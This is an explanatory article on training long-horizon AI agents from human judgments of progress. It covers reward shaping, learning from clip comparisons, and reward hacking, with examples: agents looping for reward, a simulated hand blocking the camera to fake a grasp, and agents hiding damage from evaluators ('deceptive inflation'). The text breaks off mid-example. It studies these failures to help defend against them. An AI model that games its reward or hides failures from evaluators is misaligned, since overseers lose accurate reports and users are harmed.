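# Supervising long-horizon agents by human judgments of progress, and the problem of apparent progress

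## What does it mean to train an agent by judging its progress?

An AI agent is a system that takes many actions in a row toward a goal, in software or through a robot body. The simplest way to train one is to reward it when it reaches the goal. On a long task that reward comes late, and an agent that has just started training may never earn it. So engineers often add earlier feedback from an evaluator, which is either a person or a model trained to imitate people's judgments. The evaluator watches part of the work and rates how far along it seems to be, and the training algorithm treats those ratings as reward.

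In a long-horizon task, success depends on many successive steps, and nobody knows until late, if ever, whether the task succeeded. One example is a robot arm that has to pick up a ball and put it in a box. Another is a coding agent that has to migrate a shop's customer database to a new format without losing a record. The agent must read the old tables, write and run scripts to convert them, and switch the shop's website over. A person can watch the robot from start to finish, but the migration may run for hours, and a lost record may surface months afterwards.

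### Reinforcement learning and the late reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical score. At each moment the agent is in some state: for the robot, the positions of arm, ball and box; for the coding agent, the contents of the files and the database. (In practice the agent has only camera images or command output to go on.) It takes an action, such as a small movement of the gripper or an edit to a script, and the state changes. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write as a probability for each action in each state. A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. One attempt leaves a trajectory, the record of the states passed through and the actions taken, and adding up the rewards along it gives the return:

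$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away keeps about 13% of its value. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions from high-return attempts more probable and actions from low-return attempts less probable.

Now suppose the only reward is a 1 when the ball ends up in the box. The robot arm that Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* took 200 actions in a 20-second attempt. The training method has to work out which of those actions to encourage from a single number at the end. This is the credit assignment problem, which *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the difficulty of tracing a late reward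 back to the few decisions that earned it. A common method for language models avoids the problem by giving every part of an attempt the same credit. If the coding agent converts forty tables correctly and ruins the forty-first, the forty good conversions are penalized as much as the bad one.

Successes also become rare as tasks get longer. If each stage of a migration goes right 80% of the time, a ten-stage job succeeds about one time in nine, and a fifty-stage job about once in 70,000 attempts. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) showed that, under their assumptions, the ratio of signal to noise in each update shrinks roughly with the square root of the chance of success, and so exponentially with the number of stages. An agent gets no signal until it first succeeds, which took more than 12 million samples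 in one of their simulated tasks.

Even a success carries little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the amount at less than one bit per million words or word-pieces generated, for pass/fail tasks at the edge of what current systems can do. It quotes Steve Newman, who calls the "one bit of learning per month" from month-long projects "a slow way to make progress."

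*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that the final signal cannot distinguish a movement that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work. A person watching the robot can usually tell these apart at a glance, which is why it is useful to ask people to judge progress.

### The forms a judgment can take

The most direct way to judge progress is to give it a percentage. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues had evaluators at seven universities score robot attempts from 0 to 100, in proportion to the furthest point the robot reached. A robot that lifts a ball and then drops it keeps the credit for the lift. Some projects fix the percentages in advance. The scoring guide in *ACAP* (2026) gives a robot 25% for each of four flowers it releases into a vase, and annotators mark the video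 frame where it reaches each milestone. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a test of robot policies on real machines, divides ten points among the stages of a task and takes off half a point for every retry, so a robot that fails at the last step can score higher than one that finishes after many retries.

All three projects use the scores to measure agents, but training on them is a separate decision. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) has a model produce both a success label and a progress score between 0 and 1. It bases the reward only on the success label and uses the progress score as a consistency check.

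In a second form, the judge says whether a single step left things better or worse than before. MacGlashan and colleagues had volunteers rate a virtual dog after every move, using a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) automates this by showing a model two successive views of a scene and requiring it to answer +1 if the robot is closer to the goal or −1 if it is further away. The model is instructed not to count elapsed time as progress. It also has no option to answer "unchanged", so it must score a robot that has merely paused as having advanced or retreated.

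Cabi and colleagues had annotators go through videos of a robot and sketch a curve between 0 and 1 showing how close the task seemed to completion. The top of the range was reserved for frames where the robot had succeeded. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The method suits tasks where a person can reliably tell which of two moments is further along; the team thought it a poor fit for walking, which is cyclical. Annotators largely agreed about which moments in a video were better than others, but the values they drew were often inconsistent, with one person giving 0.4 where another gave 0.6. The researchers therefore trained their reward model mainly on the order of frames within each video and discarded most of the numbers.

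That finding favors the last form, in which the evaluator gives no number and only picks the better of two clips.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The best-known version of this method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They asked people for comparisons instead of absolute scores because the comparisons were far more consistent. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in a simulated world and collected trajectories. A person saw pairs of clips from those trajectories, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, declared a tie, or declined to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices, and the agent trained on the network's output as its reward rather than directly on the person's judgments.

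The reward model assigns a number to each moment. Add up the numbers over clip A to get $R_A$, and over clip B to get $R_B$. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose the gripper closes on the ball in clip A and the model's numbers add up to 2, while in clip B the gripper drifts past and they add up to 1. The formula puts the probability that the person chooses A at 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the person chooses A, the model was roughly right, and training shifts its parameters a little. If the person chooses B, the error is about four times as large (1.31 against 0.31 on the logarithmic scale used for training), so training shifts the parameters further, lowering A's total relative to B's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the 73% to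 71%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine a zero point for the reward, and the researchers had to set one by convention.

The experiments needed little human work. Training on about 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks, while the Atari video games took 5,500 comparisons and gave more mixed results. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so an experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of people's time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, while the agent accumulated 70 hours of experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Leike, Martic and Legg estimated in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that people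 had to look at only about 0.1% of the agent's behavior, and the reward model scored the rest.

The longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* includes the raters' instructions, which told them to judge events and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. One instruction was, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." In the racing game Enduro, though, raters tended to reward any progress toward overtaking another car, even before the agent passed it. This helped a great deal because an agent exploring at random seldom passes a car. The agent trained on human choices outperformed one trained with the standard algorithm on the game's own score.

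*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where the same habit did harm. The annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and the agent got stuck repeating behavior that earned approval but led nowhere. The paper calls these traps "reward pits". In both cases the raters credited a step for where they thought it was heading, but they were right only in the case of the cars.

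### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Researchers distinguish outcome supervision, which rewards the final result of a trajectory, from process supervision, which rewards its individual steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. For outcome supervision, they marked a solution by whether its last number was correct. For process supervision, people read the solution line by line and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. A process reward model learns from such labels to score each step individually.

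Those annotators had a reference solution, and the problems were grade-school arithmetic. Nobody has a reference solution for the database migration.

Clip comparisons fall between outcome and process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) counts learning from preferences as an extension of outcome supervision, because its learner receives one verdict on a pair of whole trajectories. But a two-second clip from the middle of a longer run is closer to a step. Progress judgments are a form of process supervision, though the evaluator judges how much a step helps rather than whether it is correct, as with the labels used for mathematics. A step can be correct without helping, as when a coding agent writes a flawless conversion script for a table that nobody uses. Some process reward models for software agents are designed to measure usefulness directly. One is AgentPRM, which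 scores an action by its promise and its progress toward the goal, according to *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026).

### Real and apparent progress

Real progress is a change that brings completion of the task nearer or makes it more likely. Apparent progress is any change that raises the evaluator's score, whether or not the task has advanced. The two usually coincide. When the gripper closes on the ball, for example, the score rises and the ball is closer to the box. But the algorithm trains on the score alone, so it pushes the agent toward apparent progress wherever that is easier to produce than real progress.

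Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward through behavior that its designers would reject if they understood it. Leike, Martic and Legg saw it in the table-tennis game Pong after people stopped giving feedback early in training. The agent learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely without either side scoring, because the reward model overrated situations that no human had labeled. Ibarz and colleagues produced similar failures by freezing finished reward models and training new agents on them. In three games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. They found no persistent hacking while people kept labeling, since a rater could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. This safeguard depends on the rater recognizing the exploit, which is easier in Pong than in a migration script.

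Apparent and real progress can come apart in three places, and the repairs differ.

Converting ratings into reward can go wrong even when every rating is accurate. Suppose the robot receives its progress score as reward at every step. Holding the ball over the box scores 0.9, and letting go scores 1 and ends the attempt. With 100 steps left and no discounting, hovering gives a total reward of 90, while finishing immediately gives 1. Fu and colleagues describe a related case, in which an agent that collects many intermediate milestones and fails can receive more reward than one that succeeds by another route. Errors in a learned reward model, like the one in Pong, are also conversion errors, because they arise between the person's judgment and the reward the agent receives.

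The evaluator may be unable to see the relevant facts. OpenAI describes a simulated hand that placed itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object. Similarly, someone evaluating the coding agent might read a tidy log of completed conversions when the script has silently dropped every customer whose name contains an accent. Another camera angle would correct the first rating, and a count of records before and after would correct the second. Sometimes the missing fact is about what happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that a robot picking up its second object can look almost exactly like the same robot picking up its first.

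An evaluator may also see everything but be unable to foresee what a step leads to. In the stacking task of Cabi and colleagues, the robot had to grasp the first block in a way that would later let it set the block down safely on another. A firm grasp of the wrong kind looks like success until the robot tries to place the block. Similarly, a coding agent might number customers in a way that works for every table so far but causes collisions when the last branch office's records arrive. The evaluator could read every line of that code and still approve it. To catch such mistakes, someone has to wait for the outcome, simulate it, or know enough about such tasks to predict it.

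When people train an agent by judging its progress on long tasks, their judgments also reward it for looking as though it is finishing those tasks. How far can such judgments train an agent to actually finish them, and what would it take to make apparent progress match real progress?

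## How should a progress judgment be turned into a reward?

Even when an evaluator sees everything and rates every state correctly, someone still has to decide how much reward each rating earns.

Rate the ball on the table 0, the ball in the gripper 0.4, the ball above the box 0.8 and the ball in the box 1, which ends the attempt. One rule pays the robot the rating itself after every step. Another pays only for improvements, so that moving from 0.4 to 0.8 earns 0.4 and moving back costs nothing. A stricter rule pays signed changes, so that moving back costs 0.4. Without discounting, the totals are:

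| What the robot does | Rating paid at every step | Only improvements paid | Signed changes paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the ball straight in the box | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds the ball above the box for ten steps and never lets go | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reaches the box, then swings away and back ten times | 13.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

When the rating itself is the reward, hovering again earns more than finishing, and discounting hardly helps. A robot that holds the ball forever earns 0.8/(1 − γ), against 1 for letting go, so holding earns more at any γ above 0.2. At γ = 0.99, engineers would have to add a finishing bonus of more than 79 to make letting go at once the better choice. Without discounting, no bonus is large enough, because the robot can hold the ball until the last permitted step, then let go and collect the bonus.

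Rewarding only improvements removes the reward for standing still, but it lets the robot earn 0.4 repeatedly by undoing a step and redoing it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that led toward the goal.

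Klassen (2016) simplifies the case to a row of positions in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each earlier move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards earns more by going back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal. If each move back loses an extra 3 points, the pair of moves loses 2 points in total, the same as without the bonus.

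### Potential-based shaping

Engineers call extra rewards that guide learning "shaping". Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. A progress score is a natural candidate. Then, whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the following to whatever reward the task already pays:

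$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel because each step out of a state subtracts what the step into it added. In the ball example, without discounting, the sum is (0.4 − 0) + (0.8 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.8) = 1 − 0. When the agent discounts, the γ in the formula makes the cancellation exact. It also slightly penalizes idling. At γ = 0.99, each step spent holding the ball at 0.8 reduces the reward by 0.008.

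The theorem is that adding F to a task's reward leaves its best policies unchanged. Klassen's version of the proof starts from the equation for the value of each action, meaning the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns it into the same equation for the shaped task. So

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*_{\text{original}}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

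and every action available in a state loses the same amount, which leaves their order alone. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original. Ng and his coauthors also proved a converse: without further knowledge of the task, no other form of shaping reward carries this guarantee.

The agent can influence where an attempt ends, though not where it starts, so a leftover Φ(s_T) could change which policy is best. Klassen's statement for the undiscounted case assumes that every policy eventually reaches a single end state, whose potential is set to zero. If an attempt can end with the ball in the box, on the floor or still in the gripper when time runs out, all those endings need the same potential. If that potential is zero, a robot that finishes earns 0.4, another 0.4, and then −0.8 on the last step, for a total of zero.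 A robot that runs out of time with the ball above the box also gets a total of zero. If the engineer ends the attempt there without the final deduction, that robot keeps its 0.8.

Even if the extra rewards add up to zero, they are useful because they arrive early. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid on which its moves went as intended 80% of the time. In a harder version, it had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag by a fifth of the estimated length of the trip. This is close to the milestone scoring used for robots. The agents with shaping learned faster. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain such gains by a "reward horizon", roughly how far ahead an agent must look before the rewards separate good moves from bad ones.

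The best potential is V\*, the return the agent could expect from each state if it acted optimally from then on. With this potential, the agent would need to look only one step ahead. But knowing V\* would mean having already solved the task, so in practice people estimate it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that researchers have mostly tested potential-based rewards on grids and other low-dimensional systems, while robotics has mainly used ordinary shaping rewards.

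### Ratings alone, or ratings plus an outcome reward

Engineers who pay signed changes still have to choose whether the ratings are the whole reward or an addition to something else.

If the only reward is the change in rating at each step, the undiscounted total is the final rating minus the first. The agent gains nothing by looping or stalling, but its total reward depends entirely on how the last state looks to the evaluator. A coding agent that ends with a tidy log and a website that loads gets full reward if the evaluator gives that state the top rating of 1, even if a third of the customer records are missing.

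An evaluator who never makes that mistake can still distort the agent's choices. Suppose that when the robot lets go, the ball lands in the box 70% of the time, for a rating of 1, and otherwise bounces onto the floor, for a rating of 0. Letting go then earns an average final rating of 0.7, while holding on until time runs out keeps the rating at 0.8, so the robot holds on. The 0.8 accurately described how much of the job was done, but not the probability of success. An evaluator who rated that probability would have given the ball above the box 0.7 and lowered the rating as time ran out, so the robot would have gained nothing by waiting.

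We can solve this by adding a separate outcome reward, say 1 for a ball in the box, and giving every ending a potential of zero. Holding on then earns nothing, while letting go earns 0.7 on average. The theorem now applies, so the intermediate ratings can affect how quickly the agent learns but not which policy is best. This protects against mistaken ratings, but it also prevents good ratings from correcting a flawed outcome reward. If the outcome reward for the database migration comes from a test that counts tables but not customers, the best policy is whatever passes the test, even if a careful engineer marks down every dropped customer along the way.

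In practice the separation is weaker, because the theorem concerns the best policy and training usually stops well short of it. A good potential can get an agent to the goal before training ends, while a poor one can keep it exploring in the wrong direction throughout. Ratings therefore influence what a real agent does, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that influence.

### Praise treated as reward

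The ratings discussed so far describe states, but people who train an agent live often give praise and blame for its actions instead. If an engineer adds these up as reward, the agent can again earn reward by going in circles, as the bicycle did.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed sessions in which 46 people had trained agents either to play Tetris or to get a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five of them had given more positive reward than negative. In most tasks an agent can return to an earlier state, so with such trainers some loop is likely to earn a positive total. Without discounting, repeating that loop forever has infinite value, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Moderate discounting doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about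 50, while each key press by a trainer gave only +1 or −1.

To test this, they fitted a model to the feedback of each of the 19 people who had trained the car, then trained new agents on each model's output at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, a car that didn't reach the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. For all 19 trainers, the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per attempt than the agent at γ = 0, even though the agent at γ = 0 drove better. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all of them were driving in loops. Agents at γ = 1 typically drove well for a while and then deteriorated quickly, so a short test might have missed the problem.

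These 19 people had taught an agent that chose actions only for immediate reward, and they might have praised an agent differently if it gave more weight to future reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents that used the discount factor being tested, and the results again favored heavy discounting.

One proposal is to lower the discount factor γ to 0, so that the agent picks whichever action the trainer would praise most right now. Future praise then doesn't count, so the agent has no reason to repeat a loop of actions to accumulate it. Others have since proposed a one-step horizon to guard against deception over many steps. But at γ = 0 the agent learns only how the trainer does the task, not what the task is for. If something blocks the usual route, it can't work out another, and it won't find a better method than the one the trainer had in mind.

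In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), Knox and Stone partly solved this problem by removing the ending, so that an agent that reached the goal kept earning reward in a new round. Finishing no longer meant giving up future praise, and farsighted agents succeeded in several studies with human trainers. However, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) had found that the surplus of praise still caused trouble in tasks without an ending when the algorithm concentrated its updates near the agent's current state.

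### Praise as a comment on the action

Why would people hand out praise in a way that makes such a poor reward? One answer is that they are not trying to state how much reward a state or action deserves. They are commenting on whether the agent did better or worse than they had come to expect. Reinforcement learning has a name for that quantity, the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

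Here V^π(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under its current policy π, and Q^π(s,a) is its expected return if it first takes action a and then follows π. A positive advantage means that the action has a higher expected return than the agent's usual behavior.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a virtual-dog experiment to detect this. Volunteers had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each volunteer that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow detour around the green squares. Volunteers scored the first step of that round on a scale from −50 to 50, with negative scores for scolding and positive scores for praise. The average score was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and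 −10.8 if it had been good.

The result rules out the assumption that people score an action the same way whatever the agent did before, but it fits the advantage formula only partly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet it got the harshest average rating. The good dog that had just become worse was rated less harshly, though the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps the volunteers were partly comparing the dog's route with the best one, or had lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

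If feedback is advantage, the algorithm should use it differently. COACH, which MacGlashan and his coauthors built on this idea, makes the action just taken more probable in proportion to praise, or less probable in proportion to blame, without learning a reward function. They showed that this converges to a policy that no small change can improve, provided the feedback equals the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) extends the proof to a version that also spreads feedback over earlier actions. The proof relies on advantages averaging to zero under the agent's current policy. An agent that added up all its future feedback would therefore get a total of zero on average, and a trainer who gives more praise than blame in the long run is not giving pure advantage.

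The advantage also shrinks as the agent improves. Once the agent always chooses the right action, that action is its usual behavior, so its advantage is zero. Trainers tend to praise less as an agent learns, though they may simply be getting tired. A method that treats each rating as a fixed score for the action will score the action lower as praise fades, even if the action is still right.

MacGlashan and his coauthors showed this on a small wheeled robot. They compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. Using TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards in a row to teach the robot to stay put when it saw a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer then gave it one small reward for staying, and it drove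 forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

COACH learned all five behaviors tested on that robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three that didn't require building one skill on another. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew what kind of feedback the algorithm needed, so ordinary users might do less well.

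### Comparisons mistaken for reward

The same question arises for clip comparisons. The formula in the previous section assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Consider a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the formula predicts that people will pick each equally often, but almost anyone would pick the first.

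Regret, the amount by which an agent's choices fall short of the best it could have done, gives a better prediction. The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4 because it wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that regret matches people's actual choices better than summed reward does.

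Engineers have trained reward models on the assumption that people compare sums of reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people actually choose by regret, such a model learns the optimal advantage, A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s). This measures each action against the best possible policy rather than the agent's current one, so the best action in any state scores 0 and every worse action scores below 0.

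Using A\* as a reward would do no harm if the numbers were exact. Optimal actions would earn 0 and no action would earn more, so the best policies would stay the same at every discount factor. Applying the formula of Ng, Harada and Russell to the true reward, with the ideal potential V\*, gives exactly A\*. This may be why learning from comparisons has worked so well despite its false assumption. It may also explain why chatbots can be trained as if each reply were a separate task, which in effect sets γ to 0 in the middle of a conversation. That is appropriate if the model has learned an advantage, but hard to justify if it has learned a reward.

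The learned advantages are not exact, however, and all of them may be too high or too low because comparisons can't determine their zero point. Suppose driving in a circle has a true average advantage of −0.05 per step. If the model overrates every action by 0.1, the agent receives a reward of 0.05 per step for circling, and without discounting, circling forever maximizes its total reward. If the model underrates every action, every loop has a negative total reward, and the agent tries to end the attempt as soon as it can, even when it should continue the task.

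Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid-worlds with simulated preferences, varying the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and the amount of noise. For each of 1,080 learned models, they compared an agent that treated the model's scores as reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 cases. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better agent from whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task required the agent to finish. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

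The mistake was usually harmless in these tiny worlds, and when it did cause harm, the reason was nearly always a bias toward or against finishing. Including clips that continue past the end of an attempt, where nothing happens and the reward is zero, helps by giving the model a fixed reference point. These clips moved the score of the best action in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. The researchers also considered shifting the scores by hand so that the best action in every state gets exactly 0. They advise against it because the shift could change the best policy if people had actually been comparing sums of reward.

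### A learned progress score as a potential

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) describes a robot-learning system that builds its reward directly on the 1999 formula. The system uses a progress model trained on videos of experts doing a task. Given the first frame, the current frame and a frame of the goal, the model predicts how far along the current frame is between the first frame and the goal, as a fraction. That prediction serves as Φ, and the robot earns γΦ(now) − Φ(one step earlier). *ProgAgent* states that this reward "guarantees policy invariance" by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell.

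The theorem protects a task's existing reward from distortion by an added one. In ProgAgent's training procedure, the change in predicted progress is the robot's only reward, so there is no existing reward to protect. With an existing reward of zero, all policies tie, and the theorem guarantees only that adding the potential preserves the tie. What the robot learns must therefore come from things the theorem leaves out, such as attempts that end with the last prediction still counted, or training that hasn't run long enough for the added rewards to cancel out. This puts the robot in the same position as the coding agent whose whole reward is its final rating, with the added problem that the rating comes from a learned model, which can be wrong about unfamiliar scenes.

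The potential also changes during training. Between rounds of practice, the system retrains the progress model to give low and uncertain predictions for what the robot has recently done, so that unfamiliar scenes don't earn undeserved reward. Each batch of attempts uses one fixed version of the model, so the rewards around a loop still cancel within a batch. But the same final scene can be worth 0.9 in one batch and 0.6 in a later one, so the robot's objective changes as it learns.

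The reward may still work in practice. In simulation, ProgAgent succeeded at pressing a button in 98.8% of trials, opening a door in 73.5% and closing a window in 72.6%. Rank2Reward, another method that learns its reward from video, succeeded in 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7%. But ProgAgent also includes components for remembering earlier tasks, so its results can't be attributed to the reward alone, and the strongest competing method came within one percentage point on each task. Tan and colleagues also report that Φ rises steadily in successful attempts and stays low in a failed one. They take the low score as evidence that the robot isn't exploiting the reward. But that attempt looked like a failure, so it doesn't test the more worrying case of a failure that looks like a success.

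To get the guarantee, the engineers would need to add a separate reward for a door that is really open and set Φ to zero at the end of every attempt. The guarantee would then hold for any fixed version of the progress model, however bad its predictions, but they would need a reliable way to check that the door is open.

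## What happens when the evaluator cannot see everything?

In OpenAI's 2017 experiments on learning from clip comparisons, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the object and the camera. A single camera image doesn't record depth directly, so the hand seemed to be holding the object in the clips that evaluators compared.

Each time evaluators preferred such a clip, the reward model's score for the false grasp rose, and the robot received more reward for repeating it. The method for picking clips may have made the mistake harder to correct, because it showed people the pairs the reward model was least certain about. Once the model overrated the false grasp with little uncertainty, people would probably have seen fewer examples of it.

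The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the simulated scene, which made depth easy to estimate. They don't report how often evaluators had been fooled by the false grasp or how reliably the robot grasped objects afterwards. They describe such policies as tricking the evaluators, but they don't show that the robot intended to deceive anyone. If the hand first drifted in front of the camera by chance and evaluators preferred those clips, ordinary reinforcement would explain how the robot learned the behavior.

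### What training maximizes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when people judge an agent from incomplete evidence. Let τ be a trajectory and G(τ) its true return, meaning what the evaluator would think it was worth if they knew everything that happened. The observation function O turns the trajectory into what the evaluator actually sees, O(τ), such as a video or a log. Several trajectories can produce the same observation, so the evaluator has to guess. Their belief, B(τ′ | O(τ)), is the probability they give to each trajectory τ′ that might lie behind what they saw. How good the attempt looks is then an average over those guesses:

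$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

The evaluator compares clips by how good they look, but the standard training algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs instead of G, apart from an arbitrary constant. The policy π then trains to maximize

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\right]$$

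when it should maximize J(π), the average of the true return G.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. In the past, an image of the hand over the ball has come from a real grasp 95% of the time, so the evaluator values that image at 0.95 and every other image at 0. An honest policy, which tries to grasp the ball, produces the image in 60% of tries. It scores 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and grasps the ball in 57% of tries. A second policy blocks the camera's view. It produces the image in 90% of tries and scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, but it never grasps the ball. If these are the only two policies available, training selects the second.

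The evaluator's 95% was correct for the honest policy. It became wrong when the robot's behavior changed and the belief stayed the same.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and his coauthors split the evaluator's error into two parts. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

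$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

A bar over either symbol means the average over the trajectories that a policy produces. The paper then defines two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference, and people overestimate it more. In symbols, J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref) and Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref).
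- **Overjustification:** the policy is worse than the reference, and people underestimate it less. In symbols, J(π) < J(π_ref) and Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref).

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

The theorem compares a policy that looks best with one that truly is best. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and that the evaluator chooses by apparent return, with some randomness. If neither policy is best in both senses, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

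The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For any trajectory, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if people overestimate more or underestimate less. The grasping example does both:

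| Policy | Apparent score | True score | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp the ball | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.0285 | 0.0285 |
| Blocks the view | 0.855 | 0 | 0.855 | 0 |

The evaluator's small errors about the honest policy cancel out. Its real grasps look slightly worse than they are, at 0.95 instead of 1, and its rare false grasps look much better than they are. The blocking policy is clearly deceptive inflation. It also technically meets the definition of overjustification, but only because it never grasps the ball and so has no real grasps to undervalue.

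The theorem doesn't predict how much value the agent will lose. It covers hiding problems the agent didn't cause, as well as its own mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, the agent gives up reward to hide a bad starting state. Similarly, a coding agent that inherits a corrupted customer table might gain by keeping the damage out of its log.

### When neither trust nor suspicion works

Overjustification is easier to recognize when the agent puts effort into convincing the evaluator. In one of the paper's software examples, an agent has installed Python and should now install NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. By default, the installer prints a message only if it fails, so when there is no message, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent installed NumPy or skipped the step. The agent can also request a verbose log that proves success, but the evaluator would rather not read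 it.

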